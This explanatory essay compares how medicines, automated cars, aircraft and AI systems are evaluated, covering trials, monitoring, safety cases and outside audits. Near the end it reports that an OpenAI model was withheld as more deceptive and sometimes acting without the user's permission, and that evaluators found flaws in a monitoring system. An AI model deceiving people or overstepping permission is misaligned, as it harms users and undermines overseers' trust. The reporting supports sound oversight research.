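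Abdu and Jacobs admit that standards also have a mixed record. Large firms have promoted complicated standards to keep out competitors, and since the 1980s small groups of companies have often written standards without consulting anyone else. SPEC, which produces computer benchmarks, is an industry group, yet its rules improved as its members learned how compilers exploited them. Abdu and Jacobs do not object to governing by evaluation, but they want officials to make sure that agreed standards come before evaluations and that the public interest is represented in both.

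Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and other interested parties. The code specifies which risks developers must assess but lets them choose most of the tests.

### The case for comparable public evidence

Regulators cannot simply wait for agreement. They have to treat companies alike, and if each company describes its model's dangers in its own terms, officials cannot tell which model needs more scrutiny or whether a company has left something out. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, defend benchmarks for this reason, as the main way outsiders can compare and dispute claims about AI. Insisting on a finished standard first could also delay rules for years, and Abdu and Jacobs fear that the companies' arguments will have this effect.

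Esposito and Zhang do not think the market will supply good enough benchmarks. For example, if a better test would cost £3 million and save the public £10 million, but its maker could recover only £2 million from customers, no private firm would build it. They also expect the cost to rise as models improve, because only questions near the limit of the best models' abilities will distinguish between them, and few people can write those. They recommend public funding, independent management, open procedures and secret questions. Part of their evidence comes from micro1, a platform that supplies experts who can do this work, so that evidence may not represent the wider market.

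This is a good argument for having shared tests, but it does not make the existing ones valid, and it is compatible with using other evidence. Prandi and colleagues advise regulators to ask for a portfolio that includes benchmark scores, attacks by experts, and monitoring. Comparable scores would then help officials decide where to look more closely, which requires less of a test than deciding whether a model is safe.

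### Tests that expire

A test can lose its validity as developers train for it. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco propose that every major evaluation framework carry a sunset clause, under which a benchmark becomes invalid on a set date unless somebody has shown that it still works. They suggest watching for sudden saturation, contamination, scores that bunch together, and gains on the test that do not appear in use. They also want several evaluators with different incentives, because an evaluator who checks only their own instrument may miss a consistent error. NASA launched the Hubble telescope with a misshapen mirror after tests had confirmed its shape, because the testing equipment was set up incorrectly.

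The AI Act allows the Commission to revise the computing threshold and the benchmarks, but they stay in force until it acts. Under a sunset clause, a test would expire unless its supporters justified renewing it. That would protect the public from an outdated certificate, but it could do harm if the only test for a dangerous capability expired before a replacement was ready. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting the named test expire while keeping the duty to evaluate, and by leaving the old safeguards in place until a new test exists.

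The signs that a test is no longer useful also depend on its purpose. If every leading model completes nearly all of the simulated hospital break-ins, the exercises are saturated and a leaderboard should retire them. A regulator who uses them to decide which models need safeguards may still correctly conclude that all of them do. A more worrying sign for the regulator would be a model that scores below the threshold and then helps somebody break into a hospital.

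## Trials and monitoring in use for medicines, automated driving and AI

A benchmark score is a forecast of how a product will perform in use. Regulators of medicines ask for more than a forecast, so researchers give a drug to some patients and not to others and compare the results. Officials keep collecting reports after the drug goes on sale. Companies and officials have applied parts of this method to automated cars, and researchers have begun to run trials of AI models.

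### Trial phases, randomisation and endpoints

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials before approval. According to the FDA, phase 1 tests it in 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it in up to several hundred patients to look for side effects and early signs that it works. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. The FDA estimates that about 70 per cent of drugs get through phase 1, a third of those get through phase 2, and only 25 to 30 per cent of the remainder get through phase 3.

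In a randomised trial, a computer assigns patients at random to get the drug or not. The groups then differ only by chance, even in unrecorded characteristics. This avoids the weakness of risk adjustment in the surgeons' report cards, provided that few people drop out. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is taking the drug, so their hopes cannot influence what they report.

An *endpoint* is an outcome that a trial counts, such as death within a year. Trials record many outcomes, and a worthless drug will seem to improve some of them by luck. Under the usual statistical test, each outcome has a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a benefit that does not exist. With 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance of at least one false success is:

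1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 0.40

Researchers who pick the endpoint after seeing the results could therefore claim success for two in five useless drugs. If they name one main endpoint before the trial starts (a *prespecified endpoint*), the chance of claiming success for a useless drug stays at 2.5 per cent.

### Heart trials before and after registration

An American law of 1997 created a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers enter their endpoints in advance so that others can check whether they kept to them. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same public institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered in advance, and 17 of them showed a significant benefit on the main endpoint. All 25 published from 2000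 onwards had registered, and only 2 showed such a benefit.

Researchers in 12 of the 25 registered trials also found a significant benefit on another heart-related outcome. Without registration, they might have presented those trials as successes, and the later record would have looked much like the earlier one.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. They found that the later trials were no less likely to use a placebo and commonly had links with industry, which would normally favour positive results. But ordinary heart care had improved, making it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the public institute had become more involved in running the trials. Because every trial after 2000 had registered and none before had, the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed at the time.

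The earlier trials also more often measured outcomes such as weight or artery width, which are easier to change than the number of heart attacks. By a rough count of the endpoints that Kaplan and Irvin list, this does not explain the drop. Among trials that counted illness or death, about 7 of 14 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

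A *surrogate endpoint* is a laboratory or clinical sign that researchers measure in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, a drug can lower cholesterol within weeks, but heart attacks take years to accumulate, so a trial that measures cholesterol can be shorter and smaller.

In the 1980s doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats. The FDA had approved both, and many doctors prescribed them to heart attack survivors, believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. Its organisers first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomised only those whose extra beats had largely stopped, so everyone in the comparison had responded well on the surrogate measure.

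After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5 per cent). This is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The organisers stopped this part of the trial early, in April 1989. A doctor could hardly have noticed the harm in practice. Among 20 such patients, one would expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and about one without them, and doctors already knew these patients were at risk.

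The extra beats predicted death largely because they were a sign of a damaged heart. Suppressing them did not repair the damage, and the drugs could set off fatal rhythms. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, in which acting on a measure changes its relationship with the goal.

Kaplan and Irvin's list of trials contains a similar case. In a trial published in 1995, hormone treatment after the menopause improved women's blood fats, but in a larger one published in 2002, a combined hormone treatment increased coronary heart disease. Some surrogates have predicted outcomes much better. Treatments that reduce the amount of HIV in the blood have repeatedly prevented illness and death, so regulators accept that measurement. Researchers could establish this link only by running trials that recorded both the surrogate and the outcome.

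### The withdrawal of Vioxx

A trial with a sound endpoint can still miss harm it was not designed to measure. Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib in the United States as Vioxx in 1999. It compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis. The prespecified endpoint was serious stomach and gut trouble, which Vioxx roughly halved. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

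The November 2000 article on the trial reported 17 heart attacks instead of 20, because the researchers had stopped counting heart problems a month before they stopped counting stomach problems. Merck argued that naproxen might protect the heart. This was possible, but the trial had no placebo group, so it could not settle the question. The FDA had the warning added to the label in April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx only in September 2004, after a trial of whether it prevented bowel polyps, in which 46 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on a placebo.

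Joseph Ross and colleagues pooled Merck's placebo-controlled trials and reported in 2009 that the data available by June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal, suggested a risk about 35 per cent higher. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The total is uncertain because they extrapolated from much smaller groups of patients.

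Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to regulators, but this works poorly when the side effect is a common illness. Many older people with arthritis have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor has little reason to blame a painkiller for one. Reports are more useful when the illness is unusual for the patient. Weidinger and colleagues cite inflammation of the heart muscle after COVID-19 vaccination, which an American reporting database helped reveal. Officials then issued a warning and changed the dosing advice for males aged 12 to 17.

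### Disengagement reports in California

In 2014, California began requiring companies that tested automated cars on its roads to report *disengagements*, which are cases where the automated system fails and hands over control or the human test driver takes over for safety. The state published the counts every year along with the miles driven. Journalists divided one by the other to rank the companies, since there seemed to be no other public figure for comparing them.

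In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came first with 18,050 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo with 13,219 and Cruise with 12,221. Baidu's figure for the previous year was about 200. Its 2019 figure came from only 6 disengagements in 108,300 miles. With so small a count, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, so Baidu might have ranked third by chance. Waymo also drove more than thirteen times as far, on different roads.

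A company could raise its miles per disengagement by driving on easy roads, telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, or deciding that a takeover had not been necessary for safety. Waiting longer is dangerous, and a company that tests its cars on difficult junctions, where there is most to learn, would fall in the ranking. In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service. Cruise had an interest in saying so, but its own history supports the point. In October 2023 California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

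Disengagement reports covered only testing, so they left out the miles that driverless taxis drove with paying passengers under a deployment permit. In April 2025 the state proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of failures that affect driving, hard braking, and cars that stop and block the road. The federal road-safety agency has required companies to report crashes since 2021, which allows a more direct comparison with human drivers.

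### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published such a comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars were in 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. They were also in 85 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, though this figure is based on only a handful of crashes.

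Waymo's employees did the analysis, and their choices affect the result. Police records miss many minor human crashes, so the researchers raised the human crash rate to compensate, and a different adjustment would change the size of Waymo's advantage. The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. That is the right comparison if Waymo's cars replace typical traffic, but their advantage over sober drivers in new cars would be smaller. The figures cover ordinary streets in a few cities with little snow, so they show little about motorways or winter driving.

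Insurance claims provide a partial check, because they do not depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury than for human drivers. The advantage was only slightly smaller in a comparison with people driving new cars. Waymo took part in this study too, but the agreement between two kinds of record makes a large error in either less likely.

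### The rule of three

Injuries are common enough to compare, but deaths are much rarer. Suppose that an event has an unknown probability p in each of n independent trials, and it never happens. The chance of that is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p still compatible with the result, at the 95 per cent level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

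When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the *rule of three*, if none of 3,000 patients who take a new drug suffers liver failure, the true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, as many as 1,000 could suffer liver failure.

In driving, each mile can count as a trial. The United States has about 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet that drove 56.7 million miles without a fatal crash could still have a true rate of up to 5.3 per 100 million, more than four times the human rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher than the human one, the fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012, or 250 million, miles without a fatal crash. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles.

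Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this argument in 2016, using a slightly lower death rate. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. A large commercial fleet covers the distance much sooner, but it is already carrying members of the public while it does so.

Evaluators also have to decide which crashes count. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into several stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was involved in a fatal crash that it did not cause. A fair comparison has to apply the same rule to human drivers whose stationary cars are hit.

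### AI help for laboratory novices

Language models outscore experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, so officials fear they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether the models help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and were given eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

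A randomly chosen half of the participants could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The others had only the internet, including YouTube. All participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

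The prespecified endpoint was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a considerable effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

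Other outcomes favoured the models more. When growing cells, 69 per cent of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in the models' favour about 6 per cent of the time, just over the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was statistically significant. Researchers free to choose their endpoint after seeing the results could have reported that as the main finding. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish.

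The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it increasingly believed they were missing something.

These results show that a model's score on biology questions poorly predicted how much it helped a beginner finish the job, but they do not show that models are safe. The trial relies on a surrogate, because nobody could ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. Trained scientists, or people with more than eight weeks, might gain more from AI than these beginners did.

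### Software developers with and without AI

Coding benchmarks led people to expect that AI would make programmers faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this at METR with 16 experienced developers working on large projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. The researchers defined the effect as:

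S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Listing the tasks first mattered because earlier studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and AI can raise both without more work getting done.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 per cent. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with an interval of 2 to 39 per cent. Becker and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to less experienced developers, unfamiliar projects or later models. The gap between what people believed and what happened is the more lasting finding, because companies often judge AI tools by asking staff.

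METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new ones took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why these results are unreliable. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did join held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 (METR, 2026), which probably made refusals more common.

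Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 per cent. If the developer withholds from the trial four of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving on the remaining six is about 8 per cent. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

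Trials can avoid the refusals by comparing two models instead of comparing AI with no AI, so that nobody has to give it up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, the experiment covered only one task and did not measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

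Self-reports remain much easier to collect, and they tend to be high. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), people typically thought AI had tripled their speed. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of the value AI added to their work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees believed the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Yet METR estimated that the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Both figures can be right, because research also depends on computing power and experiments that take time, but employees' estimates of their productivity are a poor guide to how fast models improve. METR's estimate also comes from benchmark scores. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration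 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

Records of real work are another check on benchmarks. METR's standard estimate is that GPT-5.6 Sol should complete half of the test tasks that take a skilled person 11.3 hours. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that by October OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the company's research tasks lasting two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for some kinds of programming. The tasks differ, so the METR and OpenAI figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that real work is harder for agents than self-contained tests of the same length.

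Some trials have found clear benefits. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* summarises an October 2026 experiment with 133 patent lawyers, of whom 91 completed it. Independent lawyers gave higher marks to the drafts written with AI, without knowing which ones they were. When the participants later reviewed an application without AI, only the experienced lawyers had improved on average. Google funded the work and employs most of the researchers. Benchmarking the model alone could have given some indication that drafts would improve, but not that learning would depend on experience.

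### NIST's findings on monitoring after release

Trials cover a limited number of people for a limited time, so someone also has to monitor systems in ordinary use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, which check whether the system still works, whether the service stays available, how people interact with the system, whether attackers can misuse it, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society.

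They found no agreed methods for any of this. Participants often did not know what to measure, or where to report a model's bad behaviour rather than an ordinary security flaw. Incident databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often something goes wrong. In many uses nobody records the right answer, so a company cannot easily tell whether its system is getting worse.

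An AI developer may not know what customers do with its model, while a firm that builds a product on that model cannot inspect its inner workings. Sharing records could breach users' privacy or reveal trade secrets, and companies gain little by reporting their own failures. Doctors can report a suspected side effect without asking the drug's maker, but outsiders can seldom see the records that would reveal an AI system's failures.

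Workshop participants brought up Goodhart's law themselves, along with the *streetlight effect*, the habit of looking where data are easy to find. For example, a company that monitors only complaints will miss users who accept wrong answers without noticing. Participants discussed how people interact with AI more than the published papers did, and security less. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected how people interact with AI. Their report collects opinions and does not measure how common each problem is. NIST's *New Report* lists basic open questions, including how often to monitor and whether riskier uses need more monitoring.

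### Time, rare harms and replaced models

Vioxx was the same chemical in 2004 as in 1999, so an old trial still applied to the pills on sale. AI developers, however, replace their models within months. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after the companies had released newer models. A regulator can still use the trial as a baseline for repeating the experiment, but can't use it to certify later models. Automated driving has a milder form of this problem, since companies update the software while the cars are accumulating miles.

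Shorter trials keep up better but catch fewer rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, the rule of three implies that a trial needs about 30,000 users for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. At that rate, a product with 100 million users would seriously harm 10,000 people. Monitoring can cover all of those users, but it has no randomised comparison group, so it may not be clear whether the chatbot caused the harm. A company could get better evidence by releasing a new model to a random share of users first and comparing their outcomes with everyone else's, but it would still need a way to learn about harm that happens offline.

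According to Issues in Science and Technology, the FDA lets the maker of a medical device that contains AI submit a plan that sets out which changes it expects to make after approval and how it will validate each one. The plan avoids a new approval for every planned update and fixes the tests before anyone has seen the results, much as registration does for drug trials. This approach suits a device that reads one kind of scan better than a general chatbot, whose maker cannot list in advance everything the next version will be able to do.

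## Certification, safety cases, investigation and audit

A drug trial can easily miss a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, and an airliner must avoid failures far rarer than that. Aviation authorities therefore ask how the makers designed and checked an aircraft as well as how it flew in tests, and they investigate what goes wrong later. They hold each design to a required level of safety, whether or not a rival's design is safer. Operators of oil platforms and military aircraft write safety cases, documents arguing that the platform or aircraft is safe, and AI companies have begun to write similar ones.

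### Type certification

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new model of aircraft, an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to issue a *type certificate*, which confirms that the design meets the safety rules. The maker has to show that any failure that could destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about one occurrence in a billion flight hours.

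Regulators based the target for catastrophic failures on past accidents. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. A new design that did no worse would have one such accident per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion flight hours. The target is approximate because the hundred was a round number.

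No aircraft maker can prove through flight tests that a system fails no more than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the same argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

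On paper, designers can make the probability of failure very small by adding backups. If three computers each fail independently once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But if one failure in a thousand comes from a fault that all three share, they will fail together about once in a million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli objected that showing that programs fail independently would take the same impossible amount of testing. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had found in 1986 that 27 programs, written separately to one specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

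Authorities therefore rely heavily on evidence about the design process. DO-178C, the standard guidance for airliner software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and someone other than the author has to check 30 of them. Reviewers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests of that code. This evidence is a proxy too, since nobody has shown that meeting all 71 objectives produces a failure rate of one in a billion. Confidence in it rests on engineers' judgment and the good record of aircraft certified this way.

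### Incident reports and accident investigation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines.

The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA has collected the reports since 1976, and it removes names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, but a single report can reveal a danger that nobody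 had thought to test for. Reports can also improve later testing. Weidinger and colleagues mention an American database of medical device failures, where differences between racial groups led to new guidelines on whom to include in early trials.

A separate body investigates accidents, which in the United States is the National Transportation Safety Board. It has been independent of the transport department since 1975, so it can criticise the FAA. Under international rules, the sole aim of such investigations is to prevent accidents, and American law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. But the board can only recommend changes, and the FAA may decline to make them.

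### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In its final report on the aircraft (2020), a committee of the US House of Representatives described how this arrangement failed. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. A catastrophic rating would have prevented MCAS from relying on a single sensor. Boeing later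 made MCAS about four times as powerful, and key FAA officials did not know. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents who acted for the FAA said they felt undue pressure.

After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened before the fix was ready. U.S. airlines had to wait 20 months to fly the MAX again, with software that compared readings from both sensors.

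People disagreed about how much delegation was to blame. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, and a committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound overall. Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf. The agency must also check assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates decisions on critical features. This check addresses the worst weakness, since a wrong hazard rating at the start can make all later checks too lenient.

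### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer of a safety case first has to say what the system includes and where it will operate. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that a system boundary drawn too narrowly leaves out risks the designer is responsible for, while one drawn too widely includes risks the designer cannot control.

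Suppose a hospital wants a small robot to carry meals along its corridors during the day. Its main claim is that the robot is acceptably safe for this job, and three smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops before it touches anyone | Its sensors detect people early enough for it to brake | 300 test stops without a failure |
| A collision would not injure a patient | The robot is light, slow and padded | Measured impact forces, compared with a limit for frail people |
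| Staff will remove a faulty robot | It stops and sounds an alarm when a sensor fails | Trials in which engineers disabled each sensor |

The 300 stops are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 in 100, so the hospital also needs the second claim. A nurse might then ask about a patient who has fallen and lies below the sensors' view. The hospital would have to test that situation or restrict where the robot goes. It also has to revise the safety case if it later uses the robot for heavy laundry, because the impact measurements would no longer apply.

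### Piper Alpha, the Nimrod and the evidence

Britain already required safety cases for nuclear plants when the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Workers had started a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve. Lord Cullen's public inquiry (1990) recommended that operators examine all the major dangers on their platforms instead of only following detailed rules. Since the 1990s, operators have needed the regulator to accept their safety case before running a platform.

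In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft about two years earlier. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. The safety case left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases".

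Leveson argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases that people asked to show that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should look instead for ways it could be unsafe. A regulator can ask for both but has to read the result critically. In the Nimrod safety case, even the independent adviser approved work it should have rejected.

The evidence that safety cases reduce harm is thin. For a 2017 NASA report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They found support mostly from experience and expert opinion, not controlled comparisons. British offshore platforms have had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since, but even if one happened every 30 years on average without safety cases, there would be about a one in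 three chance of none between 1992 and 2026. The reforms that introduced safety cases also brought a new regulator and better equipment, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the safety cases themselves.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) similarly proposed requiring structured safety documents before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. The proposal calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

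The documents would cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company isolates and monitors the model. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, a second employee would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run. If staff did not respond to an urgent alert in time, training would pause automatically. After a serious incident, the company would look for the cause, tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings.

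The dissenting report is a sensible response to Leveson's objection. But its author and the reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model, just as Boeing's delegated engineers worked for the company that wanted to sell the aircraft. OpenAI would give auditors enough access to check the safety case, but that helps only if someone outside the company can act on what the auditors find.

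The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) does cover it, and says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI had already withheld one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission.

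Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can hold back dangerous models. Westover's first objection, that blocking deployment comes too late, applies less to OpenAI's plan, which begins during training. It is harder to answer the second, that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on loose judgments while under commercial pressure to approve, and the public would get "safetywashing". Unlike a hospital, which can list the corridors its robot will use, the developer of a general AI agent cannot list every situation the agent will meet. A written case would fall well short of proving safety, but it would still help investigators later by recording what the developer assumed.

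OpenAI wants companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

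### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic began in October with six people from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and model design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may describe in general terms what Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need permission to publish.

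OpenAI has so far offered less. In a pilot that began in July, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied them and that their computers never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

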